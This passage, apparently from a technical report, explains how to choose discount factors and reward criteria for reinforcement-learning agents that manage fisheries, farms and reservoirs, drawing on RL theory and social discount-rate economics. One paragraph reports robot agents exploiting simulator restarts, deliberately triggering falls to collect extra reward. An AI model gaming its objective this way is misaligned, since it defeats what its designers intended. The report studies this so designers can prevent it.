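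| Step length | Later income in today's terms at γ = 0.99 | Does the agent rest the field? | γ needed to rest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1,188 | Yes | 0.893 |
| Month | 94 | No | 0.9906 |
| Week | 17 | No | 0.9978 |
| Day | 0.3 | No | 0.9997 |

### The average-reward criterion

One alternative drops γ altogether. The average-reward criterion ranks policies by their reward per step over an unlimited run:

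average reward = limit, as T grows, of (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)/T

A learning agent estimates this average as it goes. It values each state by how much the rewards that follow exceed or fall short of the average, as the Waitaki hydropower model does.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that discounting is a poor fit for tasks that never end. The best discounted policy is usually defined as the one that does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. Such a policy exists if the agent can represent every possible policy, but a neural network or a simple formula can represent only some of them, so there may be no best policy among those it can represent.

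Suppose an agent can only choose what fixed share of a stock to catch. Taking 10% might give a higher discounted total than taking 20% if the stock starts depleted, but a lower total if it starts full, so neither rule is best for every starting stock. The average-reward criterion gives each rule a single score, so the agent can always rank them.

A designer could instead judge the rules from one starting state. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the beginning of an agent's lifetime, since the agent may never return to that state. The objection is weaker for a real fishery, where people must start from the stock they have now.

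They also warn that an algorithm may not maximise the average reward for every value of γ. In their example, an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. It takes the smaller reward every time when γ = 0.8, but waits for the larger one when γ = 0.9.

Average-reward methods have made progress with neural networks. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) notes that researchers commonly train simulated robots with discounting but always score them without it. *RVI-SAC* (2024) adapted a popular algorithm to the average-reward criterion and tested it on six robot tasks. The discounted version's results could depend heavily on γ, which the new version does not need. Adamczyk and colleagues developed another average-reward version of the same algorithm, which outperformed earlier average-reward methods.

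Average-reward methods are less settled than discounted ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) examines the error signal that many agents use to update their estimate of average reward. Two standard ways to calculate this error give the same result when an agent keeps its values in a table but differ when it uses a neural network, and the choice can affect performance. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significant progress on average-reward algorithms, with many fundamental statistical questions still open.

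Much of the theory also assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. Adamczyk and colleagues make this assumption, and Wan and colleagues explain that without something close to it, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy, because the agent may get trapped while exploring. The extinction of a fish stock is such a trap, because an agent managing a real fishery can't start again as it could in a simulator.

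### What a long-run average leaves out

As Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, gains and losses over a finite time don't affect the average reward. An average-reward agent would rest the field in the example above even if resting cost 1 million, because an extra 12 a year forever eventually exceeds any one-off cost, though breaking even would take more than 83,000 years.

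The agent also ignores how long a recovery takes. Suppose one plan closes a depleted fishery for five years and another closes it for 50, and both then produce 100 tonnes a year. The two plans have the same long-run average catch, although the second yields 4,500 tonnes less in total.

An irreversible loss affects the long-run average reward only if it lowers the reward in every later year. Extinction of the harvested stock does this, because the catch falls to zero permanently. But if a fleet also wipes out a turtle population and the reward function applies a single penalty, the average doesn't change. The designer would have to penalize the agent every year that the turtles are gone.

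The long-run average criterion can't rank plans for using an aquifer that gets no recharge. Every plan has a long-run average of zero, so emptying the aquifer in ten years ranks equal to making it last 1,000.

### Raising γ until the best policy stops changing

A stricter criterion, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, accounts for these temporary gains and losses. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is the best discounted policy for every γ from some point up to 1. Such a policy always has the highest possible average reward. The two fishery closures have the same average reward, but the five-year one is better under Blackwell's criterion.

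*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same idea to make language models reach answers in fewer steps. With γ close enough to 1, the model learns the shortest reasoning that achieves the highest accuracy. With a lower γ, its reasoning may become shorter but less accurate.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the γ above which every best discounted policy is also Blackwell-optimal, and they prove that it exists in any problem with finitely many states and actions. For the field, it is 0.893.

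Finding a suitable discount factor γ by trial is risky because the best policy can change and then change back as γ rises. In an example adapted from theirs, a manager can either gain 1 now, or gain nothing now, gain 6 next year and lose 8 the year after. The first option is better at γ = 0.2, the second at 0.4, and the first again at 0.6. A designer who tested only 0.2 and 0.6 might conclude that γ made no difference.

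Grand-Clément and Petrik also give a formula for a γ that is always high enough. For a problem with ten states, no reward larger than 1, and rewards and probabilities rounded to two decimal places, the formula gives a γ with about 950 nines after the decimal point. The true threshold may be far lower, but an agent could never learn with a γ that close to 1.

Reaching the threshold may not be worthwhile. For the fast-growing example stock, with yearly steps, no fishing costs and escapement set in whole tonnes, the best policy stops changing once γ reaches about 0.9996. For the slow stock, this happens at about 0.99995, an effective horizon of 20,000 years. The last change, from leaving 499 tonnes to leaving 500, adds only 400 grams a year to the fast stock's catch and 50 grams a year to the slow stock's.

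Uncertainty about the model makes the threshold harder to use. If the yearly gain from resting the field is 1 instead of 12, the threshold rises from 0.893 to 0.990, and if the gain is 0.1, it rises to 0.999. If the gain is exactly zero, resting is never worthwhile and the threshold drops to 0. An agent could not tell a gain of zero from an extremely small one, however much harvest data it had.

Boone and Tuynman's algorithm (*Towards Blackwell Optimality*, 2025) finds a Blackwell-optimal policy with a chance of error that shrinks towards zero, but in some problems it can never confirm that it has found one. They also assume that every state can be reached again, which isn't true if extinction is possible. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) shows that if a manager plans for the worst case among many possible models, the best policy may keep switching as γ approaches 1.

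### Hyperbolic discounting

An agent can also discount the near future steeply and the distant future gently. The best-known form is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t years away a weight of 1/(1+kt). With k = 0.5, the weight is 0.67 after one year and 0.17 after ten. A constant γ of 0.67 also gives a weight of 0.67 after one year, but only 0.02 after ten.

Hyperbolic discounting can make slow investments worthwhile. At a constant γ of 0.67, the later income from resting the field is worth only about 24, however long it lasts. With hyperbolic discounting, its value passes 100 once about 160 years are counted. It grows without limit as more years are added, so Naik and colleagues say hyperbolic discounting applies only to tasks with a finite horizon.

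The drawback is time inconsistency: the agent's preferences change as a date approaches. Suppose an agent with k = 0.5 can catch 100 tonnes of fish one year or 120 tonnes the next. If the choice is ten years away, the two options are worth 16.7 and 18.5 today, so the agent plans to wait. When the time comes, they are worth 100 and 80, so it catches the 100 tonnes immediately. Such an agent could keep planning to rest a stock without ever doing so. An agent with a constant γ would compare 100 with 120γ at both times and make the same choice.

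An agent can have a falling discount rate and still stick to its plan. Suppose a fishery has an equal chance of being safe, with a 1% yearly risk of closure, or fragile, with a 20% risk. The combined discount rate is 11.7% for the first year but only about 1% for the year after the 50th, because a fishery that has lasted 50 years is almost certainly safe. If the agent updates its estimate of the risk each year, it will stick to its plan. It becomes inconsistent if it starts again from the original estimate every year.

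Hyperbolic discounting also complicates learning, because an agent can no longer multiply the next state's value by the same γ each time. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* presents a method that avoids this problem, in which the agent learns values for several discount factors at once and combines them. The agent then has more values to estimate, including some at a high γ, where learning is hardest.

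### Time limits and collapses

Under any of these criteria, the algorithm ignores rewards after the end of an episode unless it includes them in the value of the last state, as Pardo and colleagues recommend. Including them is correct if the simulation stops while the resource continues, but not if the stock has collapsed, because there would be no later catches. A simulator that restarts a collapsed fishery with a healthy stock creates a similar error if the agent counts rewards from after the restart.

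Wan and colleagues' robot experiments show how an agent can exploit such restarts. In one test, a humanoid robot received a penalty of 10 each time it was about to fall, and then restarted. Agents whose training objective included rewards after the restart triggered about 164 restarts in 10,000 steps, compared with about one for agents whose objective stopped at the fall. They also earned about 30% more per step, because the extra reward from moving aggressively outweighed the penalties. In another test, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut restarts from 215 to about 2 with almost no loss of other reward.

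A designer can't simply remove all restarts from training. When Wan and colleagues did so, some robots got stuck in poor positions and others wandered into increasingly unfamiliar ones. Occasional random restarts helped considerably. A fishery simulator could likewise start its runs from many stock sizes, while treating extinction as permanent within each run.

### Longer steps and layered controllers

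The simplest way to lengthen an agent's horizon is to have it act less often. With γ = 0.99, changing from weekly to yearly steps extends the effective horizon from about two years to about 100 years, without making the neural network's learning problem harder. But an agent that sets one quota a year can't react if a survey in March finds that the stock has crashed.

Decisions can also last for different lengths of time, a case that *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) addresses for average-reward agents. Suppose a fishery lands 60 tonnes under a decision that lasts one year, then 80 tonnes under a decision that lasts four. The yearly rates are 60 and 20 tonnes, which have a simple average of 40, but the fishery landed 140 tonnes in five years, or 28 a year.

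A layered controller combines slow and fast decisions. On a farm, an upper layer could decide once a year whether to rest each field and how much nitrogen the soil should contain at the end of the season. A lower layer could apply fertiliser every week to meet that target. With γ = 0.99 in both layers, the upper one would rest the field in the example, and the lower one wouldn't need to account for later years. The Oregon hydropower scheduler works similarly over shorter periods.

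The lower layer protects only what its target measures. If the target covers nitrogen but not organic matter, a weekly agent with a two-year horizon has little reason to avoid depleting the organic matter.

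## What discount rate do economists and governments recommend?

An engineer who wants a better reason for γ than a software default can borrow a discount rate from economics. Governments use a social discount rate to compare the cost of a public project, such as a railway, a flood wall or a marine reserve, with its benefits to society decades away. Most recent recommendations lie between 1% and 4% a year, whereas γ = 0.99 with weekly steps amounts to 69% a year.

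### The Ramsey rule

Many governments start from a rule that goes back to Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save. Under this rule, a society may value a pound next year less than a pound today for two reasons. People may simply prefer to have the pound sooner, and they will probably be richer next year, so an extra pound will matter less to them.

Let δ be the rate of pure time preference, g the yearly growth of consumption per person, and μ the society's aversion to inequality. An extra pound is worth 1/c^μ to someone who consumes c. With μ = 1 it does half as much good for a person twice as rich, and with μ = 2 a quarter as much. If the society gives up £1 now for £(1+ρ) next year, it breaks even when

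1 + ρ = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^μ, which for small rates is close to ρ = δ + μg

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the UK government used δ = 0.1%, μ = 1 and growth of about 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, an economist who builds climate models, used δ = 1.5% and μ = 2 at about the same time. Those values give 4.1% with Stern's growth rate and 5.5% with growth of 2%.

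At a discount rate of 1.4%, it is worth paying up to £249,000 today to avoid a £1 million loss in 100 years, compared with £18,000 at 4.1%. Stern called for radical cuts in emissions. Lampert (2019) notes in *Over-exploitation of natural resources is followed by inevitable declines in economic growth* that most critics attacked the discount rate rather than the estimates of damage.

About half of the gap between 1.4% and 4.1% comes from different rates of pure time preference, and the other half from different degrees of aversion to inequality. For the slow fish stock in the earlier examples (r = 0.05), the best escapement is 360 tonnes at Stern's rate of 1.4% and 90 tonnes at 4.1%.

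### Should later people count for less?

Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones. Henry Sidgwick had already argued, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), that the date at which people live does not affect the value of their happiness. Stern agreed, and the 0.1% a year in the review reflects only the chance that humanity dies out, which adds up to 9.5% over a century.

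Economists who defend discounting later generations' benefits point out that people care more about their own children than about strangers 200 years away, and that governments answer to living voters. This may justify giving the present some extra weight, but a fixed yearly rate is a poor way to do it, since a parent's concern doesn't shrink by 1.5% a year as a child grows up. *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems* (Strulik, 2017) combines the two views. If living citizens may reasonably discount their own near future, but it is wrong to discount later generations' benefits, the rate should fall over time.

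Tjalling Koopmans and later Kenneth Arrow objected that zero pure time preference would require people alive now to sacrifice too much, because a small gain in every later year outweighs almost any loss today. In the simplest growth model, where capital earns a steady return R, the best share of income to save is (R − δ)/(μR). With a return of 4% and Stern's values, that share is 97.5%, as the economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out, and hardly anyone thinks people should save that much.

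Defenders of a near-zero δ can raise μ instead, because the people making the sacrifice are poorer than those who gain. With δ still at 0.1%, μ = 2 lowers the share to 49%, and μ = 3 lowers it to about a third. The model also leaves out technical progress, which would make later people richer even if no one saved for them.

Unlike capital in this model, a fish stock limits the sacrifice. With no fishing costs, even a manager who doesn't discount stops building up the stock at half its carrying capacity, which is 500 tonnes for the slow stock. But if the slow stock has fallen to 200 tonnes, reaching 500 takes about 28 years without fishing, and some of the fishers who give up their catch won't live to benefit.

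### The return on other investments

Nordhaus prefers to base the discount rate on market returns. Suppose a government spends £100 on protecting a fishery and this yields £300 in 50 years, a return of 2.2% a year. The same £100 invested at 5% would grow to £1,147, so later people would apparently be better off with the investment. Economists call this forgone return the social opportunity cost of the spending.

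The argument works only if someone makes the investment, leaves it alone for 50 years and gives the proceeds to the people who lost the fish. It also assumes that money can replace what they lost.

Market returns also vary. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, commissioned by the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) report that inflation-linked UK government bonds paid between 1.7% and 2.2% a year above inflation in June 2026. They put the extra return on shares, which is largely a reward for bearing risk, at about five percentage points. They find that, with risk treated separately, market rates are much closer to rates based on the Ramsey rule than economists often suppose.

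### What experts answer

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on the right discount rate for long-term public projects, before adjusting for risk. Their answers ranged from 0% to 10%, with a mean of 2.27% and a median of 2%. More than three-quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable, and over 90% accepted some rate between 1% and 3%. For pure time preference alone, the most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5%.

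Most of the experts did not follow the simple Ramsey rule, so they agreed more on the discount rate than on how to derive it. Their agreement also leaves a wide range of policies open for a slow resource, because the best escapement for the slow stock falls from 400 tonnes to 200 as the rate rises from 1% to 3%.

Freeman and Groom ran another survey for their review, this time of a wide range of stakeholders. The answers were consistent with a discount rate of 2%, plus close to one percentage point for risk. Many respondents expected growth to slow from 1.5% to 1% over the next century, and they strongly favoured lower rates for more distant years.

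### Why uncertainty lowers the rate for distant years

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that a planner who isn't sure of the right discount rate should use a lower one for the distant future. If 1% and 7% are equally likely, a benefit ten years away has a weight of either 0.905 or 0.508. The average is 0.707, which corresponds to a rate of 3.5%. For a benefit 100 years away, the weights are 0.370 and 0.001, and their average corresponds to a rate of 1.7%.

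The effective rate falls because the planner averages the weights, not the rates. After a century the 7% case adds almost nothing to the average, so the 1% case determines nearly all of it. If the uncertain rate follows a gamma distribution (a common bell-like curve with a long upper tail), with mean m and standard deviation s, the rate for year t is

m / (1 + s²t/m)

A mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3% give 1.9% for year 50 and 1.2% for year 100.

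This holds only if the uncertainty is lasting. If a separate coin toss set each year's rate at either 1% or 7%, the effective rate would stay at 3.9% over any horizon. Freeman and Groom tested this on UK consumption from 1830 to 2025. They found that ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and brief to lower the long-term rate much, but the possibility of a long period of slow growth lowered it by 0.75 percentage points over a century.

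Christian Gollier raised a puzzle about Weitzman's method. Averaging what £1 would grow to in 100 years, instead of what £1 received then is worth today, gives £435, or a rate of 6.3%. The same uncertainty then seems to raise the rate. Gollier and Weitzman resolved this in 2010 by accounting for how much an extra pound matters to people under each possible interest rate. Both calculations then give a rate that falls as the time horizon lengthens.

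### Official rates in 2026

In 2003 the UK became the first country to adopt discount rates that fall over time, in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending. The rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth with μ = 1, and 1% for catastrophic risk. It fell to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that.

In October 2026 the government cut the headline rate to 3%. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and committed to a new review every five years.

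Freeman and Groom reached 3% by first updating the Ramsey rule. They kept δ at 0.5%, raised μ to 1.25, lowered growth to 1.5%, and subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the chance of a rare economic disaster, since people who fear hard times have more reason to save. This gave 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after considering bond yields, their survey and other countries' guidance. They then added 1 percentage point because most public projects bring the most benefit when the economy is doing well.

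They recommended 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. Beyond that, they recommended that analysts assess the effects on welfare directly. Under this schedule, a benefit 100 years away counts for 7.8% as much as the same benefit today, compared with 5.1% under the old schedule.

For projects that pay off mainly when society is in serious trouble, such as preparing for a pandemic, Freeman and Groom recommended starting the discount rate at 1.5%. Storing water for a national drought might justify a similar rate, but their criterion is a severe economic decline, which few local droughts would cause.

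Freeman and Groom also recommended that analysts stop testing alternative rates, because the official rate should be the Treasury's single best judgement. An agent's designer has a separate reason to keep testing them: a small change in the rate can determine whether a resource stock with a tipping point survives.

In the United States, Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations. The 2003 version uses two rates, 3% and 7%, with the higher rate representing the return on private capital. A 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and, as the National Law Review reported, set a default of 2.0% for effects up to 2079, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects after 2163. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the revision began to apply to proposed rules in March 2024 and that the White House budget office rescinded it in February 2025, reinstating the 2003 text.

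Software can keep using an old discount rate after the policy changes. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that COBRA, which the US Environmental Protection Agency uses to estimate the health benefits of cleaner air, still used a 2% rate by default nearly ten months after the president ordered the change. The agency was telling staff to enter the new rates by hand.

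France has also used falling rates, as Strulik notes. A 2005 report by Daniel Lebègue recommended 4% for the first 30 years, then a rate falling towards 2%. Norway's 2014 guidance set 4% for the first 40 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2% after that.

The table converts several of these rates into discount factors. The last column shows the best escapement for the slow stock if the rate never changed and fishing cost nothing.

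| Source of the rate | Yearly rate | γ, yearly steps | γ, weekly steps | Slow stock left in the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's review | 1.4% | 0.986 | 0.99973 | 360 t |
| Median in Drupp and colleagues | 2% | 0.980 | 0.99962 | 300 t |
| UK from October 2026; lower US rate | 3% | 0.971 | 0.99943 | 200 t |
| UK before October 2026 | 3.5% | 0.966 | 0.99934 | 150 t |
| Norway, first 40 years | 4% | 0.962 | 0.99925 | 100 t |
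| Higher US rate | 7% | 0.935 | 0.99870 | None |

An American analyst who followed the circular would conclude that the fishery should keep this stock at a fifth of its carrying capacity if the discount rate is 3%, but sell every fish if the rate is 7%.

### When nature becomes scarcer

These rates are for ordinary consumption, which economists expect to grow, but the supply of wild fish, wetlands and clean rivers mostly won't grow. As people get richer, they will probably be willing to give up more of other goods for the same amount of nature.

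Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner worked out what this means for discounting in 2007. If consumption grows at rate g and the supply of a natural good grows at rate n, the price of the natural good relative to other goods rises each year by about

(g − n)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily people can replace the natural good with other things. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year and the supply of the natural good stays constant, its relative price rises by 1.5% a year when σ = 1. When σ = 0.5, it rises by 3% a year, which cancels a 3% discount rate. If the supply also shrinks by 1% a year, the price rises by 5% a year with σ = 0.5, so a given amount of the good counts for more the later it arrives, even after discounting at 3%.

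An analyst could account for the rising relative value of ecosystem services through a special low discount rate for the environment or through the prices used for each year. The UK Treasury chose prices in its *Environmental discount rate review conclusion*. Freeman and Groom support that decision, and suggest that the relative price of ecosystem services should rise at the same rate as income unless there is better evidence. Separate prices let an analyst treat a wetland and a timber plantation differently within one project.

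The effect on a slow stock can be large. If the price of its fish rises by 1.5% a year, a 3% discount rate has the same effect on the harvest as a rate of about 1.5% with a constant price, and the best escapement rises from 200 tonnes to 352. But the price of fish from one stock may not rise if shoppers can easily switch to another fish. The argument applies more strongly to things with no close substitute, such as the protection a reef gives a coast.

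Rising prices don't account for extinction well either, because an extinct species can't be brought back at any price. For irreversible losses, Freeman and Groom recommend a real options approach, which puts a value on keeping a choice open until people know more.

### Growth that comes from overharvesting

The Ramsey rule takes the growth rate as given, but some of today's growth may come from depleting natural resources. Lampert modelled a world of many fisheries, forests or farming areas, in which unsustainable harvesting yields more at first and then ruins an area permanently. Some areas have a single manager, and others are open to everyone.

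In the model, overharvesting of the open areas keeps growth and the discount rate high for a while. Once those areas are ruined, the harvest falls, growth slows and the discount rate drops. Lampert proved that the total discount applied to a distant year always ends up lower than it would have been with sustainable harvesting from the start. Delaying or slowing the change doesn't prevent this result. Policymakers should therefore discount the near future more and the far future less.

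With δ = 0.5% and μ = 1.25, growth of 1.5% gives a discount rate of 2.4%, and zero growth gives 0.5%. An analyst who took the growth rate from a period of overfishing and used 2.4% for every later year would undervalue the fish that remain after growth stops.

The model describes global harvesting that does permanent damage. An agent that manages one lake or fishery has almost no effect on a nation's growth, so its designer has no reason to make γ depend on what the agent harvests. But it makes sense for the people who set the official rate to ask what assumptions about nature went into the growth forecast.

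### Falling rates and a fish stock

A manager whose rate falls with distance from the present may keep changing the plan, as hyperbolic discounting showed earlier. Strulik avoids this by tying the rate to the calendar. The rate in year t is

αβ/(1 + αt)

The constants α and β set how high the rate starts and how quickly it falls. Managers in 2030 and 2050 use the same rate for 2060, so the later manager has no reason to abandon the earlier one's plan.

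Strulik applied the rule to a stock with logistic growth. For a fair comparison, the constant and falling rates gave a steady income the same present value. For the slow stock, α = 0.06 and β = 2 match a constant rate of 6%. This is higher than the stock's growth rate of 5%, so a manager using the constant rate runs the stock down towards zero. The falling rate starts at 12% but drops below 5% after about 23 years, and the stock eventually settles at 500 tonnes, the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield. In Strulik's model, the stock settles at that level however high the starting rate is.

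The result depends on how the manager values the catch. In Strulik's model, an extra fish becomes enormously valuable as the catch approaches zero, so the manager never takes everything at once. Most of the fishery agents described earlier, by contrast, earn the same reward for every tonne. With the same falling discount rate, no fishing costs and a full stock of 1,000 tonnes, the best plan for such an agent is to land all but about 5 tonnes immediately and then close the fishery for nearly 90 years. The stock eventually recovers if the remaining fish can still find mates.

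Strulik's rule also requires every manager to count years from the same start date. If each new manager restarted at year zero, the rate would always be 12%. Strulik cites 2010 work by Hepburn and colleagues, who found that planners who don't foresee their own changes of plan can fish a stock to extinction. An agent that uses Strulik's rule therefore needs the date as an input.

### A fixed weight for the distant future

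Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a different criterion in 1996. With any constant positive discount rate, events after some date can't change the ranking of two plans, provided that one is clearly better up to then and benefits have an upper limit. Chichilnisky called this a dictatorship of the present. A long-run average has the opposite fault, because nothing that happens in the next thousand years can affect it. The proposed criterion adds the two together:

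value = θ × (discounted sum) + (1 − θ) × (long-run level of benefits)

The weight θ lies between 0 and 1, so the distant future keeps a share of 1 − θ however far away it is.

This criterion may have no best plan. Suppose a manager discounts at 4.1% and the slow stock stands at 90 tonnes, the level that maximises the discounted sum. The long-run part of the criterion favours rebuilding to 500 tonnes, which would take about 46 years even with the fishery closed. Delaying the closure reduces the discounted value of the lost catches without changing the long-run stock level. Starting next year is therefore always better than starting now, so the manager would never start. A regulator could get around this by setting a deadline for recovery, but the criterion doesn't provide one.

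### Tonnes and megawatt-hours

The right discount factor γ depends on what the agent's reward measures. The Green Book's 3% rate is for money, but many agents' rewards are measured in tonnes or megawatt-hours, so a designer can't copy the rate directly into an agent. The table uses Freeman and Groom's values and assumes yearly steps.

| What the reward measures | What γ should include | γ |
|---|---|---|
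| People's wellbeing | Pure time preference of 0.5% | 0.995 |
| Money, after inflation | The full social discount rate of 3% | 0.971 |
| Tonnes of fish whose relative price rises by 1.5% a year | The 3% rate, less the price rise | 0.985 |

All three come from the same view of how much the future matters. If the reward measures wellbeing, each tonne already counts for less when people are better off, so using 3% as well would count the effect of growth twice. Likewise, if the simulator includes outside disasters, the rate should not include an allowance for them, such as the 1% in the old UK formula.

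National growth may also be the wrong figure to use for the people who depend on the resource. If a fishing village's income is falling by 1% a year, δ = 0.5% and μ = 1.25 give a discount rate of about −0.75%. The rate is negative because the village will need the money more later than it does now. The matching γ is slightly above 1, which makes an endless sum of rewards infinite. A designer would therefore need either a fixed horizon with an end value or a reward that measures wellbeing directly.

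For electricity, no choice of γ can correct a reward measured in megawatt-hours, because a megawatt-hour's value changes with the hour and the weather. In the earlier reservoir example, the first units of water saved were worth an average of $240 per megawatt-hour in winter, while the summer price was $60. An agent rewarded in megawatt-hours would gain nothing by saving any of that water, even with no discounting.

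## Whose time preference counts when a resource is shared?

An official discount rate applies to society as a whole, but an agent usually works for a particular person or organisation. It may choose fertiliser doses for a farmer in debt, plan voyages for a fishing firm or recommend quotas to a regulator, and its decisions also affect people who aren't born yet.

Resting the worn-out field described earlier for a year costs 100 in lost crops and raises every later year's income by 12. A farmer who pays 25% interest on a loan would value that later income at only 48, because using 100 to pay off debt saves 25 a year in interest. At the UK's official rate of 3%, the same income is worth 400. An agent working for the farmer should therefore plant the field, while an agent working for the government should rest it. The farmer may care about the future as much as the government does, and a lower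 interest rate on the loan could change the decision even if the farmer became no more patient.

### Measured discount rates

*Discounting Behavior and Environmental Decisions* (Carson and Roth Tran, 2009) reviews how people discount in practice. Most consumers don't buy efficient appliances even when lower energy bills would repay the extra cost within a few years. If an appliance costs $300 more, saves $100 a year and lasts ten years, the extra $300 earns about 31% a year, so a household that refuses it seems to discount at more than 31%. But the household may also refuse because it lacks information or cash.

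Surveys about slow environmental change give much lower rates. In one that Carson and Roth Tran cite, people would pay about 40% less for a forest programme with effects in 150 years than for one with effects in 60 years, which implies a discount rate below 1%. Another survey, about speeding up an ecosystem's recovery, implied a rate of about 2%. Richer and better-educated people tend to have lower rates, so an agent that copied its users' rates would conserve more for rich users than for poor ones.

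People also discount small sums differently from large ones, and gains differently from losses. Campaigners can be inconsistent too. Carson and Roth Tran note that environmentalists have long criticised the US Army Corps of Engineers for justifying dams with discount rates that were too low, but want low rates for climate policy.

A person's measured patience can still predict how they treat a resource. In *A Field Study on Cooperativeness and Impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons*, Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) found that people who fish for a living exploited their fishing grounds less in daily life if they made more patient choices in an experiment.

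### Two people and one fish stock

Suppose an agent manages a fishery for a fisher with a yearly discount factor (γ) of 0.8 (a 25% discount rate) and a regulator with a factor of 0.98 (a 2% rate). The agent averages their discounted totals with equal weight. It can land 100 tonnes in one year or 110 tonnes the next.

If the choice is ten years away, 100 tonnes are worth 46.2 and 110 tonnes a year later are worth 48.8, so the agent plans to wait. When the tenth year comes, the 100 tonnes are worth 100 and the 110 tonnes are worth 97.9, so the agent lands the 100 tonnes. The ranking based on the average of the fisher's and regulator's valuations reversed, even though the fisher always preferred the earlier catch and the regulator always preferred the later one.

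Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) that whenever members of a group discount at different constant rates, and the group always adopts a change that every member prefers, either the group's choices are time-inconsistent or one member's preferences determine them all.

With a γ of 0.89, halfway between the two, the agent would be consistent but would sometimes reject plans that both people want. Suppose the fishery could land 14 extra tonnes now and 100 extra tonnes in year 20 by giving up 90 tonnes in year 10. In today's terms, the change is worth about 5 tonnes to the fisher and 7 to the regulator. The agent would count it as a loss of 4 tonnes and reject it.

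Time inconsistency can ruin a slow stock. Suppose the slow stock from earlier starts full at 1,000 tonnes and fishing costs nothing. Under the plan with the highest combined value, the agent lands all but about 44 tonnes immediately, then closes the fishery for about 45 years, until the stock is back to roughly 300 tonnes. This plan offers something to both the fisher, who cares mostly about the immediate catch, and the regulator, who cares mostly about later ones. But if the agent recalculates every year with equal weights, it will land everything above 44 tonnes each time. The stock will never recover, and the yearly catch will stay at about 2 tonnes instead of 10.

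Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal argued in *Time Consistency and Time Invariance in Collective Intertemporal Choice* (2018) that a group can be consistent without a dictator if it stops applying the same rule afresh at every date. In the example, the agent would fix equal weights at the start and then multiply the fisher's weight by 0.8 and the regulator's by 0.98 each year. By year ten the fisher's weight would be 13% of the regulator's, and the agent would wait for the 110 tonnes as planned.

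The drawback is that impatient people lose their say. After 45 years, the fisher's weight would be about a ten-thousandth of the regulator's. Someone fishing there by then could fairly object to being ignored because a predecessor was impatient. Millner and Heal argue that we can't tell from people's own discounting whether a group should keep to its original plan or apply the same rule at every date.

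### Rewards that depend on history

Pitis (2023) proved a similar result for reinforcement learning in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. The usual reward depends only on the current state and action. Pitis showed that such a reward cannot combine objectives with different discount factors if the agent must be consistent over time and indifferent between options that are equally good under every objective. To meet both conditions, the reward must also depend on what happened earlier.

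Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 per step with γ = 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 per step with γ = 0.9. Always playing has a total value of 1.0 and always working has 3.0, but playing once and then working forever is worth 3.2. The agent therefore plays first and plans to start work at the next step. It faces the same choice at every step, so it never starts work and ends up with 1.0, the lowest of the three totals.

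The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its own γ after every step. After one round of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.7, while another round of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work. Millner and Heal shrink weights in the same way. The agent needs only one extra input per objective, a number that records how far that objective's weight has fallen.

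Pitis doubts that an agent should be perfectly consistent, since this would bind later generations to the preferences of earlier ones. As a compromise, Pitis proposes historical discounting, which gradually replaces old weights with current ones. In one version of the example, preferences shift during the first ten steps from constant play to occasional play. An agent that kept 90% of its inherited weights at each step gave the first decision-maker 97% of the best possible value and still adopted the new preferences later, while an agent that ignored the past gave the first decision-maker 82%.

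### Who chooses the weights?

Neither theorem determines the starting weights, so somebody has to choose them. Chapman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of power over an environmental agent. People can use the agent to impose a decision, control which options others consider, or shape what others take for granted about the world. Developers gain some of each kind when they define the reward, the possible actions and the simulated environment. For example, an agent that may only set yearly quotas will never propose closing part of the sea for a season.

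Chapman and colleagues mention the discount factor only as part of the set-up, but their argument applies to it too. A regulator may have final approval of every quota and still rely on recommendations that reflect a developer's choice of discount factor. If the stock then collapses, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. They point out that a negligence claim requires proof that the harm was foreseeable, which is difficult when nobody can explain why the agent recommended a particular catch.

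### Patience isn't enough when fleets compete

Everyone with a stake in a fishery might agree on a low discount rate and still overfish. David Levhari and Leonard Mirman showed why in *The Great Fish War* (1980), which models two countries that fish the same stock. Each country chooses its catch every year, knowing how the other's catch will depend on the size of the stock.

If the fleets leave E tonnes in the water, and the unfished stock is 1,000 tonnes, next year's stock is

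1,000 × (E/1,000)^α

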